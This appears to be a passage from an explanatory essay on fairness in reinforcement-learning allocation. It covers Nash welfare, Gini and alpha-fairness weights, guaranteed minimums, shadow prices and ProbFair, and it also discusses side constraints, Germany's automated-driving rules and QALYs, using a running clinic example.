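Mandal and Gan (2023) prove a limited guarantee in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. With n people, the policy that maximises Nash welfare gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy. For D, that guaranteed minimum is a quarter of 0.20, or 0.05, which is less than D has with no visits. For one mother among 200,000, the guaranteed minimum is practically zero.

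As with Jones and the football viewers, enough small gains can still outweigh a large need. Suppose the calls that compete with patient E's ten hours would each raise someone's chance from 0.80 to 0.85. Twenty calls outweigh helping E under the plain sum, but under Nash welfare it takes 49. This protects E much better, but a programme that could fit 49 such calls into the ten hours would still pass E over.

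### Units and zero points

Most of these functions depend on the choice of units. Suppose D's medicine comes in four doses a week and the clinic starts counting doses instead of weeks. If the same chances apply to each dose, D's expected return becomes 0.4 without a visit and 0.8 with one. The predicted benefit rises from 0.10 to 0.40, equal to A's, so a health worker who maximises the plain sum now visits A and D, even though D's health has not changed.

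Nash welfare avoids this, because multiplying one person's returns by a constant multiplies every policy's score by the same constant. Mandal and Gan require a welfare function to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and a continuity condition, and to rank any two policies using only the ratio between each person's returns under them. They prove that only Nash welfare and rescaled versions of it meet these requirements. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites this result among the reasons to use Nash welfare.

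The result depends mostly on the condition about ratios, which a prioritarian might well reject. If only ratios count, a planner cannot treat a doubling for someone in desperate need as more important than a doubling for someone comfortable. The condition is attractive when nobody knows how to compare different people's returns, but less so when everyone's return is in the same unit, as in the clinic.

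Nash welfare depends on which point counts as zero. If the clinic added 0.1 to every patient's return before multiplying, B and D would tie for the second visit, and with any larger addition B would get it. Adding the same amount to everyone's return doesn't change how the sum, maximin or the Gini function ranks the options. Alpha-fairness with α at 2, for example, depends on both the zero point and the units used for any one person.

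Designers often have to choose a zero point for technical reasons. Logarithms and most negative powers don't work for returns of zero or less, so Xu and colleagues add a positive constant to every return. The larger the constant, the closer the result comes to a plain sum, because the proportional differences between people shrink. In the clinic, a constant that an engineer adds only to prevent errors could therefore mean that D doesn't get the visit.

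A return of exactly zero causes a different problem. If the clinic had a patient whose chance was zero with or without a visit, the product would be zero for every pair, and Nash welfare could not rank the pairs. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* assumes that every policy gives returns for which the function is defined, and suggests changing the function or restricting the policies if this assumption fails.

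### Training a system with weights that move

Under both alpha-fairness and the Gini function, the weights depend on how people fare, which depends on the policy, so the system has to work out both together. One approach is to adjust them in turn:

1. Run the current policy and estimate each person's return.
2. Calculate each person's weight, from their rank for the Gini function or as 1/x^α for alpha-fairness.
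3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that most increases the weighted sum.
4. Estimate the returns again and repeat.

Siddique and colleagues adapted two standard learning methods to the Gini function in this way. They also adapted a third, which normally predicts one value for each action. Their version predicts a separate value for each user and picks the action with the best Gini score.

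They tested the three methods on simulated problems with 2, 4 and 16 users: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat from extinction, setting the lights at a junction of four roads, and sharing a data centre's bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the adapted methods gave less unequal results than the originals. In the first two, they did somewhat worse on average across users, as expected when weights favour the worse off.

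Keeping the weights fixed can fail even when they are the right ones. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action gives two users returns of 1 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 1. To maximise Nash welfare, the system should choose the first action about 58% of the time, which gives the users average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The corresponding weights are 1 divided by each return, or about 0.55 and 0.36. But with those weights fixed, both actions score exactly 2, so taking the same action every time maximises the weighted sum just as well as the 58% mixture.

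The example also shows why a fair policy may need to mix actions, which would benefit the clinic too. If the health worker applied Nash welfare to each patient's average chance over a year instead of to a single week, the best plan would be to visit A and D in about 46 weeks each and B in about 12. B's share would then change gradually as the predicted benefits changed, instead of jumping between a visit every week and no visits.

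FairDICE, Kim and colleagues' method, learns from existing records without trying out new actions. That would suit a health programme, which can't easily experiment on its patients. The method penalises policies that stray far from what the records cover, and it learns one additional number per user as that user's weight. The penalty removes the tie in the example, and fixed weights would then give the right policy if the designer knew them in advance.

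Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with three goals, using 300 recorded runs in which the system had moved at random. A policy trained to maximise the sum mostly headed for the nearest goal. It scored 0.50 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and ⅓ when one of the three goals gets everything. The policy trained for Nash welfare scored 0.996, with a total only slightly lower (0.082 against 0.086). In most of the other tests the "users" were aims such as a robot's speed and energy use, so the results are better evidence of whether the method can balance competing numbers than of how it would treat people.

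### When the worst off learn slowly

Xu and colleagues studied groups of systems that learn together, each with its own return. They prove that, in an idealised version of their method, no update lowers the group's alpha-fair welfare. They also prove that the process approaches a point where no member can raise that welfare by changing its behaviour alone, though several members changing at once may still raise it.

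Their experiments used two games about shared resources. In one, players who pick apples too fast destroy the orchard. In the other, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, a job each player would rather leave to others. Higher values of α generally produced more equal returns, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1 because the objective then depended almost entirely on the players doing worst. If those players failed to improve, everyone else's progress counted for very little. This resembles the moral objection to maximin, except that it concerns training effort rather than health workers' time.

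In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that, in similar games, the most productive groups often left one member with almost nothing. They therefore judged groups by Nash welfare as well as total return. In a game where some players must accept lower returns to hold a lever so that others can leave, the same players kept holding it. The researchers gave each player a running record of everyone's estimated returns from past rounds, which reduced the value of further gains to a player already ahead. The players then began to share the job.

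### Keeping track of past returns

A single planner also needs to remember what each user has already received. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two users who have received 10 and 0 so far. The planner can now give 0 to the first and 10 to the second, or 5 to each. With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off one, a planner who looks only at future rewards prefers the equal split, which scores 5 against 2. But counting past rewards, the equal split leaves the users with 15 and 5, for a score of 7, while giving everything to the second user leaves both with 10, for a score of 10.

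Their method learns a set of policies for different weights, so a designer can choose among them after training. They compared versions with and without a record of past returns, and added a version that could also choose actions at random. In the species problem, the record improved the Gini score and random choice improved it further. In a second test, where the system collected gold, gems and stones, the version with random choice again had the best score, although its returns were more unequal. It collected more overall, and the score also rewards larger returns, so a higher score does not always mean a more equal result.

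*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to adjust a policy trained on the sum without retraining it. A second, smaller network is trained to predict how much each action would add to the Gini score, given what each user has received so far. At run time, the system combines the original policy's preferences with these predictions, and the operator can set how much the predictions count. In the species problem, this method produced more equal populations than training on the Gini function from the start.

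The same paper's harvesting test was much less encouraging. A system gathered four kinds of crop, and the researchers recorded how much it collected of each. They tried three learning methods, each in its original form, with the added network, and with training on the Gini function:

| Learning method | Version | Total harvest | Least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | 700 | 0.01 |
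| PPO | Added network | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO | Gini training | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | Original | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C | Added network | 695 | 0.02 |
| A2C | Gini training | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | Original | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN | Added network | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN | Gini training | 619 | 0.05 |

The added network raised the total harvest for all three methods, but the system still gathered almost none of one crop. With Gini training, the least-gathered crop reached a substantial 52 under PPO but stayed near zero under the other two methods. Because all three used the same objective, the other two probably fell short because they failed to find a good policy, not because of the weights. The cause would matter to an engineer trying to fix the system, but a patient in the position of the neglected crop would get no help in either case.

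## Guaranteed minimums

Whether a fairness weight brings D a visit depends on the predictions and the size of the weight. A clinic that wants D to get visits regardless of either can instead set a floor, a minimum that the health worker must meet before trying to raise the total.

### Minimum outcomes and minimum chances

A floor can apply to each person's outcome or to each person's chance of getting help, and the two kinds protect different patients in the clinic. Suppose the floor is on outcomes, and no patient's chance of taking the medicine may average less than 0.15. Only D, at 0.10, is below that level, and a visit every other week brings D up to it. The health worker therefore visits A every week and splits the second visit evenly between B and D, for a total of 2.3. C, at 0.70, still gets no visits.

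Suppose every patient must have at least a 25% chance of a visit each week. This rule benefits D and also C, whom fairness weights could not help.

Herlihy and colleagues chose to guarantee a minimum level of help for practical reasons. A planner decides who gets help but has only indirect control over what happens to them afterwards, and some people are so much more likely than others to do well that equalising outcomes could greatly reduce the total benefit. Clinicians have also reported mental anguish when shortages forced them to deny a patient treatment altogether, and patients have little reason to join a programme that will never help them.

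### Having enough

Floors on outcomes have a basis in moral philosophy. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt wrote that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have.

Roger Crisp, another defender, sets the line at the point above which a person no longer calls for compassion. People below it have absolute priority over people above it, except where the benefit is trivial. Crisp wanted an alternative to fairness weights, which still let enough small gains to well-off people outweigh a large need, as the phone calls did in patient E's case. If the line were at 0.5, for example, E would come first however many calls there were.

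Frankfurt's version has a problem when not everyone can have enough. If 100 units are enough and the aim is for as many people as possible to reach 100, a planner should raise one person from 99 to 100 rather than another from 10 to 90. Knight notes in *Enough Is Too Much* that later sufficientarians avoid this by aiming to bring people as close to enough as possible. Crisp avoids it by giving more weight to those furthest below the threshold.

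Another difficulty is inequality above the minimum. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, recounts Paula Casal's example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of delicious meals and fine films, and its managers give all of it to a few patients. That seems unfair, though nobody has too little. Some sufficientarians accept the result because they think these inequalities stop mattering once people are free from duress. Others add a separate rule for distribution above the minimum. An AI system that maximises total utility once everyone has the minimum already has such a rule. But if all the patients would enjoy the luxuries equally, the total is the same whoever gets them, so this rule wouldn't prevent the favouritism.

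Knight objects mainly to giving absolute priority to reaching the line. With the line at 100, a sufficientarian must prefer two people at 100 each to one at 200 and the other at 99, so one person gives up 100 units to bring the other a single unit. The same holds even if a billion people would each have to give up 100. Crisp could answer that one unit is a trivial benefit, but then at some point a minute increase in a benefit's size would take it from counting for almost nothing to outweighing everything above the line. Knight instead treats having enough as one important goal among several. The objection also applies to floors in software, because an ordinary constraint has absolute priority. It rules out any policy that misses the floor, even one that would double the total.

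Another question is where the line should go. Richard Arneson argues that a small change in the facts should not make a large difference to what we ought to do, and that most of what people need comes in degrees. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker view that avoids this jump, in which the extra weight given to worse-off people shrinks to nothing as they approach the line. Timmer replies that theories without such lines also have jumps. Rawls, for example, put basic liberties ahead of any amount of wealth. Timmer also thinks that a line can belong to the best theory of justice even if no fact about human nature determines where it goes. A society might then settle the level politically, much as it sets a voting age.

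These arguments give less direct support to a guaranteed minimum of help. Sufficientarians usually ask whether people have enough welfare, or enough ability to do the things that matter in life, and a patient with a 25% chance of a visit could have far too little of both.

### Shadow prices in the clinic

To add floors to a summed objective, an engineer sets a constrained decision problem:

maximise E[G₁] + E[G₂] + … + E[G_N], subject to E[Gᵢ] ≥ cᵢ for every person i

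Here cᵢ is the lowest expected return allowed for person i. A floor on help instead requires each person's chance of being helped to be at least some minimum.

With a 25% floor on help, the clinic's four patients use up one of the two weekly visits between them. The health worker can distribute the other as before, by predicted benefit. A takes three-quarters of it, which makes A's visit certain, and B takes the last quarter, which raises B's chance to a half. The total is

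1.7 + (1 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.25 × 0.15) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 2.3125

compared with 2.4 without the floor. In practice, the health worker would visit A every week and draw the second patient at random, with B twice as likely to come up as C or D.

A constraint's shadow price is how much the total would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Suppose the clinic lowers D's floor from 0.25 to 0.24 and gives the difference to B. The total gains 0.01 × 0.30 from B and loses 0.01 × 0.10 from D, so it rises by 0.002, which makes the shadow price of D's floor 0.20 per unit of chance. For C's floor, the shadow price is 0.30 − 0.15, or 0.15. A and B already have more than the minimum, so loosening their floors doesn't change the total.

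These prices let an engineer turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The optimiser adds each person's shadow price to the benefit of visiting them:

| Patient | Chance of a visit | Predicted benefit | Shadow price | Benefit plus price | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
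| D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 |

A visit to D now counts for 0.30, three times its predicted benefit, so the floor acts like a fairness weight of 3 on D. In the same way, it acts like a weight of 2 on C.

The weights can't replace the floor, though. With weights of 2 and 3, a visit to B, C or D scores exactly 0.30, so the optimiser can choose any of them. Visiting A and B every week scores as well as the random draw, so the weights don't guarantee anyone a quarter chance. Raising D's weight to 3.1 would give D the second visit every week, and lowering it to 2.9 would give D no visits. The weights are also 2 and 3 for any floor up to a third, so they don't show whether D should get a visit 1% of the time or 33%.

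A floor also holds when predictions change. If D's predicted benefit fell to 0.02, a health worker maximising Nash welfare would stop visiting D. Under the floor, D would keep a one-in-four chance of a visit, while the shadow price would rise to 0.28 and the equivalent weight from 3 to 15. Someone who shares Knight's worry about absolute priority could monitor the shadow price and set a maximum, above which the clinic relaxes the floor.

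Raising the floor for everyone at once initially lowers the total by 0.35 per unit, the sum of the reductions for C and D. Above a floor of one third, B is at the minimum too, so any further increase has to come out of A's visits and lowers the total by 0.65 per unit. The highest possible floor is 0.5, at which all four patients have an even chance and the total is 2.175.

### Promising a visit by a deadline

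Patients might prefer a definite promise, such as one visit every month, to a chance of one. But such a promise is hard to combine with the Whittle index, which ranks people by a score that depends only on their own condition and probabilities.

Herlihy and colleagues considered making a person's score rise as their deadline approaches. This seems to work for one person but can fail for several, because whether someone gets help depends on how their score ranks against the others', and the others have deadlines too. For example, a clinic might be able to make only one visit a week and promise each of four patients, A, B, C and D, a visit every four weeks. If A gets the first three visits, then B, C and D all fall due in the fourth week with the highest possible score, and two of them miss out. To prevent that, the planner has to consider everyone's deadlines together, and the main advantage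 of the index was avoiding such joint planning. Herlihy and colleagues also wrote the whole schedule as a single optimisation problem, but the work of setting it up grows exponentially with the number of periods.

Li and Varakantham's planner leaves the scores unchanged and helps the people with the highest ones, but when somebody is about to miss a guaranteed minimum, that person replaces the lowest-ranked of those selected. In their simulation of 100 people, each person was guaranteed at least two visits in every 50 steps. They prove that waiting until the last moment is the best way to meet the guarantee under certain conditions on a person's probabilities, which ensure that help does more for that person the longer they wait. The proof deals with one overdue person at a time, so it doesn't show whom to visit when three patients fall due in the same week and the clinic can make only one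 visit.

### ProbFair

Herlihy and colleagues replaced the deadline with a minimum chance of help at every step. Their method, ProbFair, gives each person a fixed chance between a lower and an upper limit, and the chances must add up to the number of people the planner can help at a time. Since the chances don't change, the planner doesn't need to track anyone's deadline.

ProbFair chooses the chances that give the highest total time in the good state over the long run. The program handles the two types of people described earlier in different ways:

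1. It divides the available help between the two types in some proportion.
2. Among people for whom further help does less and less, it raises the chances step by step wherever the total rises most.
3. Among people for whom further help does more and more, it ranks them by how much they would gain from moving from the lower limit to the upper one. It puts as many as possible at the upper limit, starting from the top, and nearly all the rest at the lower one.
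4. It repeats this for many different divisions and keeps the best.

Herlihy and colleagues prove that the result comes as close as the designer likes to the best total that any set of fixed chances can achieve.

The planner then has to pick people at random each week without going over budget. If the clinic drew separately for each patient, it would sometimes select only A and sometimes all four. ProbFair uses a linked draw that always selects the right number of people and gives each person their assigned chance.

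In the main test, the researchers simulated 100 people with randomly generated probabilities. The planner could help 20 of them at each of 180 steps. The results are averages over 100 runs, on a scale where giving no help scores 0% and the Whittle policy without a floor scores 100%:

| Policy | Average number of times even the least-helped person gets help | Share of the achievable benefit |
|---|---|---|
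| ProbFair, floor of 0.056 | 10 | 88.7% |
| ProbFair, floor of 0.1 | 18 | 80.8% |
| Strict rotation | 36 | 57.0% |

A floor of 0.1 for 100 people commits half of the 20 places at every step but reduces the benefit by only about a fifth. Some of the committed places go to people whom the planner would have helped anyway, and the others still do some good. Part of the loss is also unrelated to the floor. ProbFair scored 97.4% with no floor because, unlike the Whittle policy, it ignores how people are currently doing.

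One of the methods compared with ProbFair did slightly better. It follows the Whittle ranking but reserves some places, at random times, for people who haven't yet had their guaranteed help. It scored 90.8% when it guaranteed help once every 18 steps and 81.5% when it guaranteed help once every 10, the intervals that match ProbFair's two floors. It also spread help more evenly. ProbFair has a proof that its total is nearly the best possible for fixed chances and this method doesn't, but a programme manager might reasonably choose it given these results.

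The comparison also included a method that works more like a fairness weight, whose reward falls steeply as someone becomes less likely to be doing well. It scored 85.1% and distributed help almost as unevenly as the plain Whittle policy. So in this test, the lower of the two floors produced a better total than the altered reward and was also better for the people the ranking neglects.

A second set of simulations used a model of patients with sleep apnoea, who have to wear a breathing mask every night. Support such as phone calls adds an average of 0.7 hours of use per night. ProbFair kept about 80% of the benefit on average, and this changed little with the proportion of patients who rarely used the mask.

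Fixed chances can leave long gaps between visits because the draw doesn't depend on how long D has been waiting. With a 25% chance each week, D can expect 13 visits a year but has a one-in-ten chance of getting none in any given eight weeks.

### Floors out of reach

A guaranteed minimum chance of help can't exceed the number of places divided by the number of people. For ARMMAN, with 1,000 live calls a week and 200,000 mothers, the limit is 0.5% a week. Guaranteeing that much would use every call and turn the system into a lottery. Over 40 weeks, a mother would still have less than a one-in-five chance of getting a call.

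A floor on outcomes may be impossible to meet at any budget. If the clinic required everyone to have at least a 0.25 chance of taking the medicine, D could not reach that floor, because even a visit every week brings D only to 0.20. An optimiser that raised D's shadow price until D reached the floor would never stop raising it. D would get a visit every week, however much worse off that left the others, and the clinic would still miss its target.

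The designer then has to decide how to treat people who fall short of the floor. Counting how many patients reach it would be a mistake, because D can't reach it and would get no visits, much as in the objection to Frankfurt's version. The designer could instead use the highest floor that everyone can reach. For the clinic that is 0.20, which gives D a visit every week and is the same as maximin. The designer could also set each person's floor according to what is possible for them. D's might be 0.15, which would give D half of the improvement that visits can bring.

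### Help that changes little

A patient can receive the full guaranteed minimum and hardly be better off. For example, a guaranteed 25% chance of a visit raises patient D's chance of taking the medicine only from 10% to 12.5%.

How much a small share of help achieves depends on which of ProbFair's two types a person belongs to. The two examples used earlier to show when a sum spreads help cover both types. In one, help raised a person's chance of recovering from 0.1 to 0.4. Helping that person a quarter of the time brings 40% of the improvement that constant help would bring. In the other, help raised the chance of staying well from 0.5 to 0.9, and helping a quarter of the time brings only an eighth of the improvement. For people of this second type, meeting a floor through scattered visits wastes much of the help. A clinic could do better by giving them the same number of visits in one unbroken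 stretch, such as three months out of every twelve.

But visits that do little for the patient can still correct a wrong prediction. If a visit to D really added 0.35 instead of the predicted 0.10, the records from 13 visits a year would show D taking the medicine in about six of the weeks with a visit, rather than the two or three the prediction implied. Because the weeks with a visit are chosen at random, comparing them with the other weeks works like a small randomised trial.

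### Overlapping groups

A programme may find it easier to set floors for groups than for individuals. Li and Varakantham note that their method can also guarantee a region or community a minimum total number of visits. Such a floor does not determine which members receive the visits. If the planner still ranks people by benefit, the visits will go to those who would gain most, as happened among the high-risk mothers at ARMMAN.

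Groups also overlap, and a programme can meet every floor it has set while neglecting people who belong to two of the groups at once. Suppose a programme serves four equally large groups of mothers and gives them these chances of a call:

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40% | 0% |
| Older | 0% | 40% |

City, village, younger and older mothers each have a 20% chance of getting a call on average. This meets a 20% floor for each group, even though half of the mothers never get a call. Setting floors for combinations, such as younger city mothers, would solve this, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce over a million combinations.

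Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, developed a way to handle this many floors. It works like a game between two parts of a program, a learner and a regulator:

1. The regulator finds the group that is furthest below its floor and gives it extra weight. If every group meets its floor, it adds no weight.
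2. The learner finds the policy with the highest weighted total, using standard reinforcement learning.
3. They repeat these steps, each responding to the average of what the other has done so far.

The weights are shadow prices, and they add up for people who belong to several groups. If older mothers had an extra weight of 2 and village mothers an extra weight of 1, a gain to an older village mother would count four times as much as the same gain to someone in neither group. The regulator doesn't have to list a million groups if it has a search routine that can find the worst-off group directly.

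Eaton and colleagues prove that versions of this method get close to the best total within a practical number of rounds, including when the groups are combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. They tested a simpler version, which they prove reaches the best total only in the long run. In the test, an agent moved around a small network whose points belonged to three groups and gave rewards of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step. Without floors, the agent went to one of the points with the highest reward and stayed there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, it learned within a few rounds to divide its time so that all three groups met the floor. Ignoring travel time, the floors lower the maximum reward from 0.3 per step to 0.2. The three groups didn't overlap, so only the proofs support using the method with a million overlapping groups.

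The method produces a mixture of policies that meets the floors on average, but any one policy in the mixture may fall far short of them. If the clinic drew its second patient once and kept to the result for a year, D would have a one-in-four chance of 52 visits and a three-in-four chance of none. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for every floor it misses, with no credit for exceeding a floor, so that a surplus for a group under one policy can't offset a shortfall under another. The clinic could avoid the penalty with a single policy that draws again every week.

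## Limits on how a person may be treated

A clinic could guarantee patient D a visit every week and still treat D badly. Suppose that when the clinic listed D on a noticeboard as someone who skips the medicine, other patients took theirs out of fear, and shame raised D's own chance of taking it from 0.10 to 0.50. D would then be well above the outcome floors the clinic considered, but most people would still object to the noticeboard.

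A limit on treatment forbids acting in a certain way, such as shaming a patient in public, or deciding on certain grounds, such as a patient's disability. It applies regardless of the outcome for the person. Unlike a floor, it doesn't guarantee anyone help, so a clinic could respect every such limit and never visit D.

### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as "side constraints", which restrict how people may pursue any goal. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) recounts his example of a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. Someone trying to minimize rights violations would sacrifice the innocent person. A side constraint forbids this because doing so would use that person as a tool for other people's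 purposes.

Minimising violations of individual protections is also a summed objective, because it adds up violations instead of health or happiness. An AI pursuing it can therefore sacrifice one person whenever doing so lowers the total.

Critics find Nozick's constraint against violating rights puzzling. A 2005 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera argues that if violations are so terrible, it makes more sense to prevent as many as possible, even by committing one. Nozick answers with his version of the separateness of persons, which holds that nothing makes up for the loss to the person sacrificed.

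That answer may not support an absolute ban. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can agree that using people as tools is wrong and still think a large enough disaster would justify it. Nozick left open whether a constraint could be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe.

Nozick's constraints would also do little for patients who need help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought a legitimate state could only protect life, liberty, property and contracts, which rules out a tax-funded clinic. A designer can use constraints of this form without accepting his list of rights.

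### Penalties and hard constraints

To keep the clinic's system from using the noticeboard, an engineer might subtract a penalty from the reward each time it does. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the noticeboard raises every other patient's chance of taking the medicine by 0.02. D's own gain is too small to affect the result:

With 200 other patients: 200 × 0.02 − 5 = −1

With 300 other patients: 300 × 0.02 − 5 = +1

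The system leaves D's name off the board in the smaller clinic and posts it in the larger one. A penalty of 50 would only raise the threshold for posting it to about 2,500 patients. As with Jones and the football viewers, enough small gains will outweigh any finite penalty.

A hard constraint removes the option. The engineer's problem becomes

maximise E[G₁] + E[G₂] + … + E[G_N], using only permitted actions

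and the program deletes the noticeboard from its list before comparing totals. The number of other patients then makes no difference. This also avoids a problem with learning by trial and error, since a system that learns from penalties may have to shame some patients before it learns to stop.

The constraint has to apply to each action separately. Engineers often cap the expected number of violations over time instead, which brings back the goal that Nozick rejected. If putting D's name up this week would prevent three such notices next month, a system with a cap might put it up to stay under the cap. *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, explains that a side constraint forbids a violation now even if refraining means you will commit many more later.

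A rule against making a decision for a particular reason is harder to program than a rule against an action. A clinic may skip D because a visit would do little, but perhaps not because D is disabled, and the visiting schedule looks the same in both cases. Removing disability from the system's inputs may not be enough, because other inputs can reveal it. The American system that predicted patients' costs disadvantaged Black patients even though race was not one of its inputs.

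### The German driving code

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and car company executives, to write ethical rules for automated driving. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 9 covers accidents that a car cannot avoid and has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
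- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, since a car programmed to injure as few people as possible will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting several. The commission defends the third part by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. If the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, it was in the interests of even the people it later harms. This resembles the argument about the headache pill.

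The condition about equal reductions is hard to meet. A rule that protects the larger group would help someone who usually walks alone less than someone who usually walks with others, and might leave the person who walks alone worse off.

The commission's ban on offsetting relied on a 2006 decision by Germany's Constitutional Court about hijacked aircraft. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others would reduce the victims to mere instruments. The commission therefore rejected killing one person to save several. But it thought the answer might differ when all the people involved are already in immediate danger, and its members could not agree on those cases.

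The law that followed in 2021 adopted only part of Rule 9. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) points out that the law bans weighting lives by personal characteristics but neither bans offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save as many people as possible. The ban on weighting lives this way remains in Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2003), as amended in May 2026. After a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants' lives first, a 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's.

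Kirchmair criticises the law for leaving open whether a car should save the larger group. In surveys, most people want it to, and European human rights law gives states a duty to protect life. German legal scholars mostly reply that offsetting lives against each other violates human dignity, which the country's constitution declares inviolable. Both sides accept the ban on weighing personal characteristics, which is probably why it was easier to write into law than a rule about numbers.

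### A planner that spreads risk

Most driving decisions carry only a small risk of a collision, which the car can shift from one person to another. By passing a cyclist at a greater distance, for example, a car might lower the cyclist's risk and raise its own. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed software that makes such choices explicitly. It works in four steps:

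1. Generate many possible paths, and calculate the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. Set aside paths whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no other path remains.
3. Give each remaining path a cost for risk, travel time and comfort.
4. Take the path with the lowest cost, then plan again a moment later.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates harm from the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these estimates to American crash records and deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

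The cost for risk combines four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Average risk across all road users |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Maximin | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A deduction for risk to people who helped to cause it |

The Bayes term is the summed objective divided by the number of people. The others pull against it, as an invented choice between two ways of passing a cyclist shows. Risks are in thousandths, and the example uses only the first two terms, with equal weight:

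| Path | Risk to the car | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Close to a barrier | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

A planner that minimized only the average risk would pass close to the cyclist. Adding the equality term makes it pass close to the barrier instead, even though the total risk is higher.

The responsibility term covers people who break traffic rules, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, because vehicles create most of the danger. The deduction is always less than the whole risk, so everyone's risk still counts. But the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker.

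Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. One minimised only the car's own risk, and the other ignored risk altogether. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's risks were about the same under the new planner as under the one that minimised only the car's risk, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower.

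In the simulated accidents, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the new planner and the selfish one, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The test is therefore better evidence that the planner redistributes the risk it calculates than that it prevents injuries. The Technical University of Munich (2023) announced plans to test the planner on the road.

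*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that risk calculated from an automated car's perspective generally differs from risk from other road users' perspectives, so reducing risk from the car's perspective may even increase it from theirs.

Only some of the planner's protections are strict limits. The exclusion of age and gender is one, because the planner leaves them out of its calculation whatever the benefit. The maximum risk is also a limit, except when every path exceeds it. The planner weighs its other protections against benefits, so below the maximum, a faster journey can still make up for a little more risk to a cyclist.

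Excluding age has a drawback for the people it is meant to protect. An older pedestrian is more likely to die than a younger one hit at the same speed, so software that ignores age will underestimate the older person's risk and protect them less well.

### Disability and the value of a year

Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, death as 0, and a year in worse health usually as a value in between. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the method as a sum of utilities. Many countries compare treatments by their cost per QALY.

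Suppose a treatment would give each of two patients ten more years of life, but one has a disability, and a year lived with it counts as 0.6 on the scale. The treatment then produces 6 QALYs for that patient and 10 for the other. A planner who can treat only one of them and maximises total QALYs will choose the patient without the disability, even though both would gain the same number of years.

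The rating may also reflect other people's fears. According to the textbook, most sighted people would rate blindness very low because they imagine having to relearn how to live. That low rating makes a blind person's additional years count for less. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, argues that insurers who rely on QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic conditions.

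QALYs can also favour disabled people. A treatment that raised the second patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years would add 2 QALYs, while a patient in full health would gain nothing from it. The overall effect therefore depends on which treatments are compared. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026), a notice from a professional society for health economics, reports a study that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. Even if disabled people do not lose out overall, ten years of life for the second patient still count as 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for a patient in full health.

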